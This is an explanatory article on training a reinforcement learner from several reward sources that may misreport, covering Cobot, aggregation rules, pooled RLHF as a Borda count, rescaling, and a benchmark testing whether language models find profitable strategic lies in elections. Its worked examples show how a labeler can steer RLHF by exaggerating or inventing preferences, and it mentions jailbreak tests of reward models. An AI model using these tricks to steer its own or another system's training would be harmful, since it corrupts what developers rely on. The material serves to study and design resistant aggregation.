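# Training a reinforcement learner from several reward sources that may misreport

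## Several reward sources, one learner, and reports that can be false

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores how well the action went, and shifts towards behaviour that earns more. Textbooks usually describe a learner with one source of rewards, but in practice rewards often come from several people, companies or programs with different goals. A participant who knows how the learner combines the rewards may benefit from reporting false ones. Research on this problem draws on mechanism design, the part of economics that studies how to write rules for self-interested participants.

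An early system of this kind was Cobot, a chat program in the text-based virtual world LambdaMOO. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues report letting it act unprompted from 10 May to 10 October 2000, mostly in the Living Room, a public room that usually held between five and twenty users. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, bring up a topic (in four ways), start a "roll call" (a local word game in which users sign up to a sentiment, in two ways), remark on the mood of the room, or introduce two users to each other. Any user could type a command to reward or punish it. Hugs and spanks also counted, at a lower value. Cobot credited all feedback to its most recent action. It took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 reward and punishment events from 254 users, or about one for every twenty actions.

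The designers learned a separate value function for each user, which estimated the future reward to expect from each action in each situation, and chose actions using a mixture of the policies for the users present. They had three reasons for not pooling the feedback into one value function. Users differed so much that a pooled learner would have had to discover that who was in the room mattered most. Keeping track of some 250 possible attendees would also have multiplied the situations to learn about, and feedback was scarce. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) reports fewer than 700 feedback events a month. Finally, the designers expected a few users to do much more than their share of the training, and did not want those users' tastes to determine how the agent behaved with everyone else.

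Of the 254 users, 218 gave 20 or fewer feedback events and 15 gave 50 or more. One person, "User M", gave 594, nearly a fifth of the total. The policy that Cobot learned for User M chose roll calls with probability 0.99. For "User S", who gave 69 events, it chose social commentary with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 if all nine actions were equally likely. For most users, the learned policy stayed close to equal probabilities because their feedback was too sparse or too inconsistent to reveal a preference.

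The average reward fell during training, which would normally count as failure, but Isbell and colleagues argue that it did not mean users were growing dissatisfied. Users' tastes changed as the novelty wore off, and those who had got what they wanted stopped sending feedback. Users M and S both sent less feedback as Cobot's behaviour came to match their preferences. Silence could mean contentment or indifference, and both appear as zero in the log. Some rewards were also credited to the wrong action. Cobot still answered people who spoke to it, but when a user rewarded an answer, the reward went to Cobot's most recent unprompted action.

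The 2006 account also describes how Cobot kept statistics on who interacted with it most, and how users began competing to climb the list of its favourite "playmates". One user announced how hard she had worked to overtake another. The list was not a training signal, but users changed how they treated the program once they knew what it counted.

### States, policies and returns

The standard model of a learner's problem is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function $r(s,a)$ that scores action $a$ in state $s$. A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to each action in each state. Cobot's state included the room it was in, which mattered to at least one user, who followed it to its quiet home room, trained it there, and seemed to want different behaviour there than in the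 Living Room.

The return of a policy is the reward it can expect to collect over time. Researchers compute it over a fixed number of steps, as a long-run average per step, or with later rewards discounted. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a small discounted example. A corridor has three cells. A step to the right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the learner where it is. Entering the last cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. From the middle cell, the return $V$ of always moving right satisfies $V = 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.9 \times V$, so $V$ is about 0.976. From the first cell, the return is about 0.857. With a single reward function, policies can be ranked by their return, and the learner's only task is to find the best one.

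With several sources that is no longer so. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set the problem up with $k$ sources. Source $i$ has a true reward function $r_i$, so each policy has $k$ returns, $J_1(\pi), \dots, J_k(\pi)$, and no single policy need be best on all of them. The learner never observes $r_i$. It receives a report $\hat r_i$, and an aggregation rule $f$ turns all the reports into one policy:

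$$\pi = f(\hat r_1, \dots, \hat r_k).$$

Source $i$ then receives $J_i(\pi)$, which depends on its true reward $r_i$ even if its report was false. The source therefore benefits from an accurate reward estimate in the learner only if that estimate leads to a policy with higher $J_i$.

Kleine Buening and colleagues measure the overall outcome by average social welfare, $W(\pi) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i J_i(\pi)$. They evaluate a policy by its suboptimality, which is the best attainable welfare minus the welfare attained, and by its approximation ratio, which is the welfare attained divided by the best attainable. The ratio is easier to compare across problems but awkward when returns can be negative.

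### Three sources and two issues

We can compare aggregation rules using a small example. A learner must settle two issues, and we summarise its policy with two numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, each between −1 and +1. Issue 1 might be how often a chat assistant brings up politics, with +1 for always, −1 for never and 0 for half the time. Issue 2 might be whether its tone is formal (+1) or casual (−1). The learner achieves intermediate values by randomising between the extremes.

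Source A has values (3, 1), source B has (−2, 1) and source C has (−2, −1). A source's return is the sum of its values on the two issues, each multiplied by $z$ on that issue, so A's return is $3z_1 + z_2$. This is a two-dimensional case of the set-up in Kleine Buening and colleagues, who take each source's reward to be a weighted sum of known features. For their positive results, they also assume that the available policies fill a box such as this square.

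| Policy $(z_1, z_2)$ | A's return | B's return | C's return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | 4 | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| (+1, −1) | 2 | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| (−1, +1) | −2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| (−1, −1) | −4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The three sources' values add up to −1 on issue 1 and +1 on issue 2, so the total return is $-z_1 + z_2$. It is largest at (−1, +1), where the returns are −2, 3 and 1, for a total of 2 and an average of 2/3. No intermediate policy does better, because the total is linear in each $z$.

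The welfare-maximising policy gives A −2, whereas A's favourite policy, (+1, +1), would give it 4. A puts more weight on issue 1 than either B or C does, but B and C together outweigh it. C gets 1 and would get 3 at its own favourite, (−1, −1). B already has its favourite policy. So if a rule picks the welfare-maximising policy when everyone is honest, A and C could gain by misreporting, provided a suitable false report exists, while B has nothing to gain as long as the other two are honest. If A's favourite policy were chosen instead, average welfare would fall from 2/3 to 0, which is a suboptimality of 2/3 and an approximation ratio of 0.

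### Rewards without a common unit

The last column of that table adds A's return to B's, which assumes that one unit of A's return is worth as much as one unit of B's. Often nothing justifies that assumption. Shelton, in *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*, imagines a home entertainment system in which every resident has a dial for rewarding the choice of programme. A resident who habitually turns the dial twice as far as another should not get twice the control over the television.

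In the running example, suppose A has the same preferences but reports them in a smaller unit, so that its values become (6, 2). A still ranks every pair of policies as before, but the sources' values now add up to (2, 2), and the policy that maximises the total changes to (+1, +1). This happens even though no source has lied and only A's unit has changed.

Doubling is the simplest case, but Shelton points out that any transformation of the returns that keeps their order causes the same problem. Returns can still be compared within a source. If policy $\pi_1$ gives a source a higher return than $\pi_2$, the source prefers $\pi_1$. But the returns don't determine how much weight that preference deserves against another source's opposite preference. A designer can assume a common unit, as the running example does, or look for another quantity that is comparable between sources. Shelton used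 a share of a fixed budget of votes.

The difficulty also arises when the sources are not people. Shelton's other examples are an elevator scheduler that trades passengers served per minute against waiting time, and a portfolio manager that trades profit against risk. There is no motive to misreport when a goal is written into a program, but there is still no natural rate for converting passengers per minute into seconds of waiting. Keeping the sources' rewards separate at least preserves the information a designer needs to set a rate. If the television's reward is just the number of people paying attention, for example, a reward of 2 does not show which two people they are.

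### Noise, malice and strategy

A report can be false for different reasons, and the remedies differ. Suppose C's report overstates its dislike of a formal tone. C may have made a mistake, may want to sabotage the learner, or may have worked out that the overstatement will move the policy towards what it likes.

Slips and inattention produce noise, such as the misdirected rewards in the Cobot logs. More data helps if the errors scatter evenly around the truth, but they may not. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets of human ratings used to train language models and found that annotators' inconsistency was skewed in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by over 13 points on a 100-point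 scale. They conclude that researchers should check whether annotators' responses are preferences at all before asking how to combine them. This is a fair challenge to methods for combining reports, because giving annotators a reason to be honest helps little if they make up their honest answers on the spot.

Work on malicious reporting usually ignores the attacker's motives and instead limits how much data the attacker can corrupt. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe research in which an adversary can corrupt a small fraction of the training samples, in some papers only by flipping preferences and in others by also altering the recorded behaviour. The goal is to learn a policy that remains tolerable whatever the corrupted samples contain.

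The misreporting considered here is strategic, meaning that a source has preferences over policies and misreports only when doing so gets it a policy it prefers. Its behaviour is therefore predictable in a way that slips and sabotage are not, because one can compute its best report from the rule and the other reports. One can then try to change the rule so that the best report is the true one. The line between strategy and sabotage is not always sharp. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats strategic feedback and data poisoning together, since both are attempts to steer a model through its training data. But a rule that rewards honesty does not protect against a saboteur, because it would lead the saboteur to report hostile preferences truthfully and would then count them.

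It is hard to say how much strategic reporting happens in real training. The same work holds that annotators become strategic once they understand the aggregation rule. Shelton, who also worked on Cobot, wrote that users who know they are training a system will use all kinds of "reward strategies" to steer it, though Isbell and colleagues give no figures for this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that labelers can shape the data because they are inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated, or because of how the platform's contracting process selected them. These are good reasons to expect strategic reporting, but they are not measurements of it, and the theory mostly analyzes what a source could gain by reporting strategically.

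### Reports in the form of comparisons

People find it hard to write down a reward function, so the most common form of report today is a comparison: here are two outcomes, which is better? In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method for adapting language models to human preferences, developers fit a reward model to many such comparisons and then train a policy on that model. The fitting step relies on the Bradley–Terry formula. If a source's total reward for outcome $\tau_0$ is $r(\tau_0)$ and for outcome $\tau_1$ is $r(\tau_1)$, the source prefers $\tau_0$ with probability

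$$P(\tau_0 \succ \tau_1) = \frac{e^{r(\tau_0)}}{e^{r(\tau_0)} + e^{r(\tau_1)}}.$$

The probability of each answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The two answers are equally likely when the difference is zero, and the higher-reward option becomes almost certain to be picked as the difference grows. In the running example, (+1, +1) is worth 4 to A and (+1, −1) is worth 2, a difference of 2, so an honest A picks the first about 88% of the time. Between (+1, +1) and (−1, +1), the difference is 6, and it picks the first 99.8% of the time.

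The model thus estimates the intensity of a preference from how consistently a source chooses, so a source can misreport without any single answer looking false. If A picks the formal tone in 98% of those first comparisons, the fitted difference is 4, and A's value on issue 2 appears to be 2 when it is really 1. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows more generally that when labels carry some randomness, the policy that RLHF produces responds continuously to the intensity of the preferences people report, and people can manipulate it.

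The formula also puts everyone's rewards on a log-odds scale, which gives them a unit of sorts. This does not solve Shelton's problem, because if a careful annotator and a hasty one have equal stakes in the outcome, the careful one will be more consistent, and the fitted model will assign that annotator larger rewards.

### When honesty is the best reply

Each source's return depends on the other sources' reports as well as its own, so the sources are playing a game. We can require honest reporting to meet a stronger or weaker condition in this game.

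A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each source, in which no source gains by changing its own while the others keep theirs. Truthful reporting is a Nash equilibrium if honesty is a best reply to everyone else's honesty. Strategyproofness asks for honesty to be a best reply to anything. Writing $\hat r_{-i}$ for the reports of all sources except $i$, a rule $f$ is strategyproof if

$$J_i\big(f(r_i, \hat r_{-i})\big) \;\ge\; J_i\big(f(\hat r_i, \hat r_{-i})\big)$$

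for every source $i$, every false report $\hat r_i$ and every set of other reports $\hat r_{-i}$, whether those are true or not. Economists also call this dominant-strategy incentive compatibility. Under a strategyproof rule truthful reporting is always a Nash equilibrium, because "whatever the others report" includes the case in which they report the truth.

The converse fails. Take two sources that both value policy X at 2, Y at 1 and Z at 0. Each names a policy. If they name the same one the learner adopts it, and otherwise it falls back on Z. The first source's return is then:

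| The other source names | Naming X (the truth) | Naming Y (a lie) |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 1 |

When the other source is honest, honesty is a best response (naming Z also yields 0), so truthful reporting is a Nash equilibrium. When the other source names Y, honesty lowers a source's payoff by 1, so the rule is not strategyproof. A source could ignore the others' reports under a strategyproof rule, but here it must guess them. Both naming Y is also an equilibrium, and so is both naming Z, which leaves each source with nothing. Garrido-Merchán makes the same point with a standard coordination game in which a player's equilibrium payoff ranges from 2/3 to 2, and concludes that "the algorithm converged to a Nash equilibrium" is not a claim about performance.

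With comparisons, honesty needs a slightly different definition because even an honest source's answers are random. Kleine Buening and colleagues call a source truthful if it draws its answers from the Bradley–Terry formula with its true rewards. They compare expected returns when it does this with expected returns when it draws answers using some other reward function. They do not let a source flip individual answers after drawing them, because it might only be correcting an unlucky draw, and strategy and noise would be harder to tell apart.

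Exact strategyproofness is often too strict a requirement, particularly when the learner must estimate rewards from a limited number of comparisons. A rule is ε-strategyproof if no source can gain more than ε by misreporting, whatever the others do. This subtracts ε from the right-hand side of the inequality above. The guarantee is useful only if ε is small relative to what a source could gain. In the running example, A could never gain more than 6 over the welfare-maximising policy, since its return there is −2 and its highest possible return is 4. An ε of 0.1 would leave A little reason to misreport, while an ε of 5 would be almost no guarantee. The gain is in the source's own units, so the problem of scales applies here too.

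A designer can focus on rules that make honesty an equilibrium because, by the revelation principle, letting the sources lie does not enlarge the set of outcomes the designer can reach. Suppose that under some rule each source has an equilibrium strategy, such as "report three times my true value on issue 1". A new rule can ask for true values, do the tripling itself, and pass the results to the old rule. Any lie to the new rule leads to a policy that the source could have brought about under the old one but chose not to. Truthful reporting is therefore an equilibrium under the new rule, and the policy is the same as before. If the old strategies were best replies whatever the other sources did, truthful reporting under the new rule is too.

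To use the construction, the designer must know the strategies and build them in, and the sources must be able to report everything those strategies depend on. A handful of comparisons may not convey all of that. The sources may also play an equilibrium other than the truthful one, as the case of X, Y and Z shows. The construction is mainly useful for proving limits. If no truthful rule can reach an outcome, no rule that relies on lying can reach it in equilibrium either.

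## Adding up the reports, and why exaggeration pays

The most common aggregation rule is to accept every report as given, add the reported reward functions, and train a policy to maximise the sum. If the reports are honest and share a unit, that policy maximises social welfare. In the running example, the policy is (−1, +1).

Suppose A reports 5 on issue 1 instead of its true 3. The sum on issue 1 rises from −1 to +1, and the learner switches to (+1, +1). A's return rises from −2 to 4, while B's falls from 3 to −1 and C's from 1 to −3, so total welfare drops from 2 to 0. Any report above 4 would have caused the same switch. A doesn't need to know the threshold, because a report of 500 leads to the same policy as a report of 5.

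C can also gain by lying. It wants a casual tone, but A and B together outweigh it on issue 2. If C reports −3 there instead of −1, the sum on issue 2 becomes −1 and the learner moves to (−1, −1), where C gets 3 rather than 1. Total welfare again falls from 2 to 0.

If reports can be any size, a source that is losing an issue can always reverse the result with a larger report. B and C can outweigh A's 5 on issue 1 by reporting −3 each, A can then report 7, and so on. There is therefore no Nash equilibrium in which each source sticks to one report.

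### What a cap on reports does

Suppose the designer allows only values between −M and +M. Suppose also that the issues are separable, meaning the learner can set $z_1$ and $z_2$ independently and each source's return is the sum of its returns from the two issues. The learner then sets $z$ to +1 on any issue where the sum of the reports is positive, and to −1 where it is negative.

If a source has a positive value on some issue, raising its report there can move $z$ on that issue from −1 to +1 but never the other way, and it doesn't affect the other issue. Reporting the cap, +M, is therefore at least as good for the source as any other report, whatever the other sources send, and sometimes better. The same argument gives −M for a source with a negative value. Economists call such a strategy weakly dominant.

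If every source does this, the learner receives M, −M and −M on issue 1 and M, M and −M on issue 2. It picks (−1, +1), the majority's choice on each issue. In the running example, that happens to be the welfare-maximising policy, so the cap repairs the damage from A's lie. But the reports no longer contain any information about strength of preference. Suppose A's true value on issue 1 were 50, and M were at least that large. The best policy would then be (+1, +1), with a total return of 47. A would still report M, as it did when its true value was 3, and the other reports would not change either, so the learner would again pick (−1, +1), for a total return of −45.

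Tightening the cap doesn't restore it. With M = 3, A can no longer exaggerate on issue 1, but C can still flip the outcome on issue 2. With M = 1, nobody in the example has any reason to lie, because clipping turns every honest report into +1 or −1. A designer who foresees this may as well ask each source which direction it prefers on each issue and count votes. By the revelation principle, honesty is then a dominant strategy. Rescaling each source's reports to a common range is another remedy, but it allows different lies.

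### Sources that want something moderate

In the running example, every source wants each $z$ pushed as far as it will go. A source with a moderate goal could overshoot by exaggerating, so it might seem to have less reason to do so. *The Battling Influencers Game*, by Wu, Zhu and colleagues, studies this case. Each of several "influencers" sends a report from a bounded set, and the learner (their "receiver") takes a weighted sum of the reports. Each influencer wants to minimize the squared distance between that sum and its own target.

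Suppose a learner averages reports from two influencers, reports can range from 0 to 6, and the first influencer's target is below 3 while the second's is above 3. Honest reporting is not generally an equilibrium. If the second influencer reports its target, the first does better by reporting a number below its own target. The second then does better by raising its report, and this continues until the reports reach 0 and 6. That is the only pure equilibrium, and it leaves the learner at 3 regardless of the exact targets.

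If both targets lie on the same side of the centre, say at 1 and 2, the influencer that wants 1 reports 0, the lowest value allowed. The influencer that wants 2 then brings the average to exactly 2 by reporting 4, as if its target were on the opposite side of the centre.

Wu and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If all the targets differ, then in every pure equilibrium at most one influencer reports anything short of the boundary of the permitted set. If one does, the learner's output equals its target. So having a moderate target spares at most one influencer from exaggerating to the limit, and even that one usually misreports. They also find that the extreme report is weakly dominant for influencers whose utility is linear, like the returns in the running example. This matches the capped-sum result, although their learner moves in proportion to the reports while a welfare-maximising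 learner jumps to a corner.

To choose its best report, a source with linear utility needs to know only its own preferences and the sign of its weight in the sum. If the source has a target instead, its best report depends on what the others are sending, although it can respond to their current reports without knowing what they really want.

To see whether the theory carries over to preference learning, Wu and colleagues simulated two labelers who each preferred whichever response lay closer to their ideal point. The true ideal points were −0.1 and 0.3, and each labeler could pretend to have any ideal point between −1 and 1. Each labeled 10,000 random pairs, and a standard maximum-likelihood fit then estimated one ideal point from the pooled data. When both were honest, the estimate was 0.103, close to the average. The first labeler then found its best lie, an ideal point of −0.536, which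 moved the estimate to −0.101. The second then claimed an ideal point of 1, which moved the estimate to 0.209. The first switched to −1, which brought it to 0.024, and after that neither could improve its result.

The first labeler ended up closer to its target than under mutual honesty, and the second ended up further away. The simulation shows that a fitted preference model behaves enough like an average for the theory to apply. But these labelers could rerun the training and relabel all their data between rounds, so the simulation doesn't show that people would adjust their reports in the same way.

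### Lying about what one does not care about

Exaggeration is the obvious lie when issues are separable, but when each option combines several issues, a source can also gain by reporting a preference it doesn't have. Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions. Action $a$ has the features (1/2, 1/2) and action $b$ has (3/4, 0). The first source values these features at (1, 0), so it gets 1/2 from $a$ and 3/4 from $b$. It is indifferent to the second feature but reports (1, −1), as if it disliked that feature.

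They apply this lie to two published RLHF methods, assuming enough data for perfect estimates. One maximises total welfare, and the other, MaxMin-RLHF, the return of the worst-off source. The second source's true values differ between the cases.

| What the learner maximises | Second source's values | Scores of $a$ and $b$, honest | Scores of $a$ and $b$, after the lie | Liar's true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
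| Sum of returns | (0, 1) | 1 and 3/4 | 1/2 and 3/4 | 1/2 → 3/4 |
| Lowest return | (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 and 3/8 | 0 and 3/8 | 1/2 → 3/4 |

Under the sum, the invented dislike cancels the second source's liking for the second feature. Plain exaggeration would also have worked, since any report of (c, 0) with c above 2 tips the sum in favour of $b$. Under the worst-off rule, the lie lowers the liar's reported return from $a$ to 0, so the learner switches to $b$. This reduces the second source's return from 1/2 to 3/8. The table assumes that the learner must commit to one action. If it can randomise, it picks $b$ with probability 4/7 after the lie, and the liar gets 9/14, which is still more than 1/2.

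In the running example, the worst-off rule with honest reports makes the learner pick (0, 0), where everyone gets 0. No policy gives all three sources more than 0, because four times A's return plus B's return plus five times C's is zero at every policy. For the same reason, no source can gain by misreporting its two values while the others are honest. Any policy that gives it more than 0 would give one of the others less than 0, so the learner would pick (0, 0) over that policy. Truthful reporting is therefore a Nash equilibrium here, but the total return is 0 instead of 2.

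That protection disappears if sources can shift their whole reward function up or down. If A subtracts 10 from its reported return for every policy, that return is at most −6, while B and C never fall below −3. A then always looks worst off, so the learner picks A's preferred policy, (+1, +1). The subtraction would not change the choice under a sum, because it lowers every policy's total equally. Sources also can't make this shift through comparisons, because the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences. But then the designer has to decide what counts as zero for each source, and a worst-off rule depends heavily on that choice.

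Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which a single source destroys nearly all the welfare by overstating a feature that nobody values. In a numerical version, ten sources value feature 1 at 0.1 each and nothing else, and an eleventh values only feature 2, at 1. Action $a$ has the features (0.9999, 0, 0), and action $b$ has (0, 0.01, 0.99995). With honest reports, $a$ scores 0.9999 and $b$ scores 0.01, so the learner picks $a$ and the eleventh source gets nothing. If that source instead reports (0, 0, 1), claiming to value only feature 3, $b$ scores 0.99995 and the learner picks it. The eleventh source gains 0.01, and total welfare falls from 0.9999 to 0.01. In the general construction, the remaining welfare can be arbitrarily small.

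The liar's report is no larger than its true values, so a cap on the size of reports would not have ruled it out. The example depends on the other ten sources caring little. If each had valued feature 1 at 1, $a$ would have scored about 10, and no single report the size of the liar's could have overturned it. Kleine Buening and colleagues define welfare as an average but state the loss for total welfare. The loss in average welfare is the total loss divided by the number of sources, but the share of attainable welfare lost is 99% in both cases.

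### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

All of this assumes that the learner estimates a separate reward function for each source. Standard RLHF usually pools everyone's comparisons instead, without recording who made them, and fits one reward model. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the labels but is missing from the model's input, the main example being the labeler's identity. They prove that the fitted reward then ranks outcomes by their Borda count, a score from voting theory that here equals the average probability that a labeler prefers the outcome to another one.

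The reason is short, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give it in a few lines. The fitting step adjusts the score $r(y)$ of each outcome until the win rate that the model predicts for it equals the win rate in the data:

$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}}\right],$$

where $z$ is an outcome drawn at random from those in the comparisons. The right-hand side rises with $r(y)$, so a higher win rate always means a higher fitted score. The result holds in an idealised setting, with unlimited comparisons and a model free to give every outcome its own score. A real reward model must generalise across outcomes, and Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which it then ranks a response below another that every labeler likes less. Many developers also replace split labels with the majority's answer before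 fitting, which yields a different voting rule, Copeland's, that counts how many head-to-head contests an outcome wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* stresses that developers end up with such a rule even when they meant to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

A Borda count can disagree with the sum of returns because it replaces each labeler's reward for an outcome with its rank among all outcomes, which tends to flatten extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, slightly annoys the majority and matters enormously to the rest. Giving the information yields a higher total return, but it loses most comparisons and gets a lower fitted reward. A better fitting method can't fully solve this, because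 populations with different total returns can produce identical pooled comparisons.

Such flattening takes away A's favourite lie. Suppose the three sources in the running example compare the four corner policies equally often, and honest sources answer by the Bradley–Terry formula. A already picks a policy with $z_1 = +1$ over one with $z_1 = -1$ at least 98% of the time, so a report of 5 instead of 3 adds almost nothing. In fact no set of answers from A could make either policy with $z_1 = +1$ win. (A could still gain weight by supplying more comparisons than the others, as User M did with Cobot.)

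C, however, can lie successfully. Its true values are (−2, −1), and it answers as if they were (−3, −6).

| Policy $(z_1, z_2)$ | Total return | Win rate, all honest | Win rate, C lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | 0 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| (+1, −1) | −2 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| (−1, +1) | 2 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

C's lie changes the policy with the highest win rate from (−1, +1) to (−1, −1), which raises C's return from 1 to 3 and lowers total welfare from 2 to 0. C does this mainly by pretending to prefer (+1, −1), which it dislikes, to (−1, +1), its honest second choice and the chief rival of its favourite, (−1, −1). An honest C would pick (−1, +1) in that comparison 88% of the time. C needs the losing policies as decoys, because it could not have changed the result if the learner had compared only (−1, +1) and (−1, −1).

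Siththaranjan and colleagues note that voting theorists have long known about this incentive. They show how pooling affects a real reward model, but don't measure how labelers respond to the incentive. They trained the model on a public dataset in which half the comparisons reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness, then tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. The pooled model preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness half and 52.4% for one trained only on the helpfulness half.

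Their remedy is to estimate a range of possible rewards for each answer and score the answer by the low end. In one version this cut the rate from 32.1% to 13.4% with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. With strategic labelers it might encourage a different lie, since scoring by the low end gives weight to whoever reports the lowest rewards, much as a worst-off rule does.

### How often would a source find the lie?

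C's lie about pooled comparisons took some calculation, and a source that can't do it may as well be honest. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that measures how often language models find such lies. The model plays one of five voters. Its prompt contains its true ranking of three, four or five candidates, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order. A program tries every ballot the model could cast and records which ones would elect a candidate the model prefers to the one who would win if it voted honestly. The model's answer can then be scored without human judgement.

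The benchmark covers five voting rules: plurality, Borda, approval, instant-runoff and Copeland. In exactly half of its 600 elections, a voter can gain by lying. Each of the four prompt versions gives the model a different instruction: to vote sincerely, to get the best winner it can, to remember that honest voting matters, or to act as an expert on voting. Running four models on every election with every prompt gives 9,600 responses.

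Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues have published the benchmark's design and three baselines but none of those responses, so there are no results yet on how often language models lie or how well they do it. A voter who is always sincere finds none of the profitable lies, by definition, and an exhaustive search finds all of them. The third baseline, a voter who casts a random valid ballot, finds one in 22.0% of the elections where one exists. The rate is 29.9% under instant-runoff voting, 26.9% under plurality, 21.7% under Copeland, 18.7% under approval voting and 12.8% under Borda.

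Successful lies thus make up the smallest share of possible ballots under Borda, the rule that pooled RLHF resembles, but that doesn't make them hard to learn. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite a study in which Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate elections with limited information. Borda was comparatively easy for the networks to exploit, and instant-runoff voting was comparatively hard.

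Even a full set of results would be weak evidence about human labelers. The benchmark's voter sees every other ballot and knows the rule exactly, while a labeler typically sees neither the other labels nor the training procedure. The voter casts one ballot in an election of five people with randomly generated preferences, whereas a labeler answers many comparisons and may not care what policy results. By design, a lie would help the voter in half of the elections, so the benchmark doesn't show how often that opportunity arises in real data. People also have to work out what they want, whereas the language model is given a ranking to pursue.

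The benchmark also doesn't include a rule that adds up reported strengths of preference, so it can't test plain exaggeration. Exaggeration is the easiest lie to come up with, because A doesn't need the other reports or any arithmetic, only the knowledge that it wants more politics and that bigger numbers count for more.

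## Rescaling reports to a common range

Exaggeration pays under a plain sum because nothing limits the size of a report. A designer can take that advantage away by dividing each source's reported returns by a measure of how widely they vary, and only then adding them:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_i \frac{\hat J_i(\pi)}{S_i}.$$

Here $\hat J_i(\pi)$ is the return that policy $\pi$ would earn if source $i$'s report were true. Under range scaling, $S_i$ is the gap in this return between the source's best and worst policies, $\max_\pi \hat J_i(\pi) - \min_\pi \hat J_i(\pi)$. Under variance scaling, it is the standard deviation of $\hat J_i(\pi)$ when $\pi$ is drawn from a fixed distribution over policies. If the issues are separable and source $i$ reports the value $\hat v_{ij}$ on issue $j$, the designer can also give every source the same sum of absolute values by setting $S_i = \sum_j |\hat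 v_{ij}|$.

In the running example, range scaling and the fixed sum come to the same thing. A source's best policy earns it $|v_1| + |v_2|$ and its worst earns the negative of that, so the range is always twice the sum. For variance scaling, suppose the four corner policies are equally likely. The standard deviation is then $\sqrt{v_1^2 + v_2^2}$. (The figures for the running example in this and the following calculations come from working through the definitions, not from a published source.)

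| Source | True values | Range or fixed sum | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.95, 0.32) |
| B | (−2, 1) | (−0.67, 0.33) | (−0.89, 0.45) |
| C | (−2, −1) | (−0.67, −0.33) | (−0.89, −0.45) |
| Sum | (−1, 1) | (−0.58, 0.25) | (−0.84, 0.32) |

With honest reports, every column leads to (−1, +1), the welfare-maximising policy.

It is easy to prove that multiplying one's rewards no longer helps. Suppose a source reports $c\,\hat r_i + d$ instead of $\hat r_i$, with $c$ positive. If every policy runs for the same number of steps, each return becomes $c\hat J_i(\pi) + D$, where $D$ is the same for all policies. The range becomes $cS_i$, so the scaled return is

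$$\frac{c\hat J_i(\pi) + D}{cS_i} = \frac{\hat J_i(\pi)}{S_i} + \frac{D}{cS_i}.$$

The last term doesn't depend on the policy, so it can't affect the choice. The standard deviation also grows by the factor $c$, so the proof covers variance scaling. If A reports in a smaller unit and sends (6, 2), it still gets (0.75, 0.25). If it claims 500 on issue 1 and keeps its 1 on issue 2, it gets (0.998, 0.002), and 0.998 is too little to outweigh the 1.33 that B and C have between them.

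After range scaling, the learner can't distinguish a source that has a lot at stake from one that just uses large numbers. If A's true value on issue 1 were 50, scaling would turn its values into (0.98, 0.02) and the learner would still pick (−1, +1), the same serious mistake it makes under a cap on reports.

### Why the returns need scaling, and what it costs

Scaling the raw rewards $r(s,a)$ would take less computation than scaling the returns, but it would not give the sources equal influence. Suppose two sources both report rewards between 0 and 1, but the first rewards a state in which the learner could spend all its time, and the second rewards a state that it can reach at most once every 100 steps. The first source's average return can vary by 1, and the second's by only 0.01. The second source could gain influence without leaving the permitted range by falsely reporting a reward for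 every step on the way to its favourite state. Scaling the returns prevents it from gaining overall weight this way.

The forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which is about combining several utility functions in one agent, also scales expected utility over the agent's policies, because policies are what the agent controls. It leaves out any utility function whose expected value is the same under every policy. One reader objected that range scaling lets far-fetched possibilities determine each utility function's weight. The author replied that the range covers what the agent can expect from its available policies, not the best and worst outcomes imaginable.

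To find the range, the designer has to train one policy to maximise a source's reported return and another to minimise it. This adds two learning problems per source, or six in the running example, before the learner starts on the combined problem. Training also rarely finds the exact optimum. If it misses a source's best policy, the designer underestimates the range, and rescaling gives that source too much weight. These errors therefore tend to favour sources whose rewards are hard to optimise.

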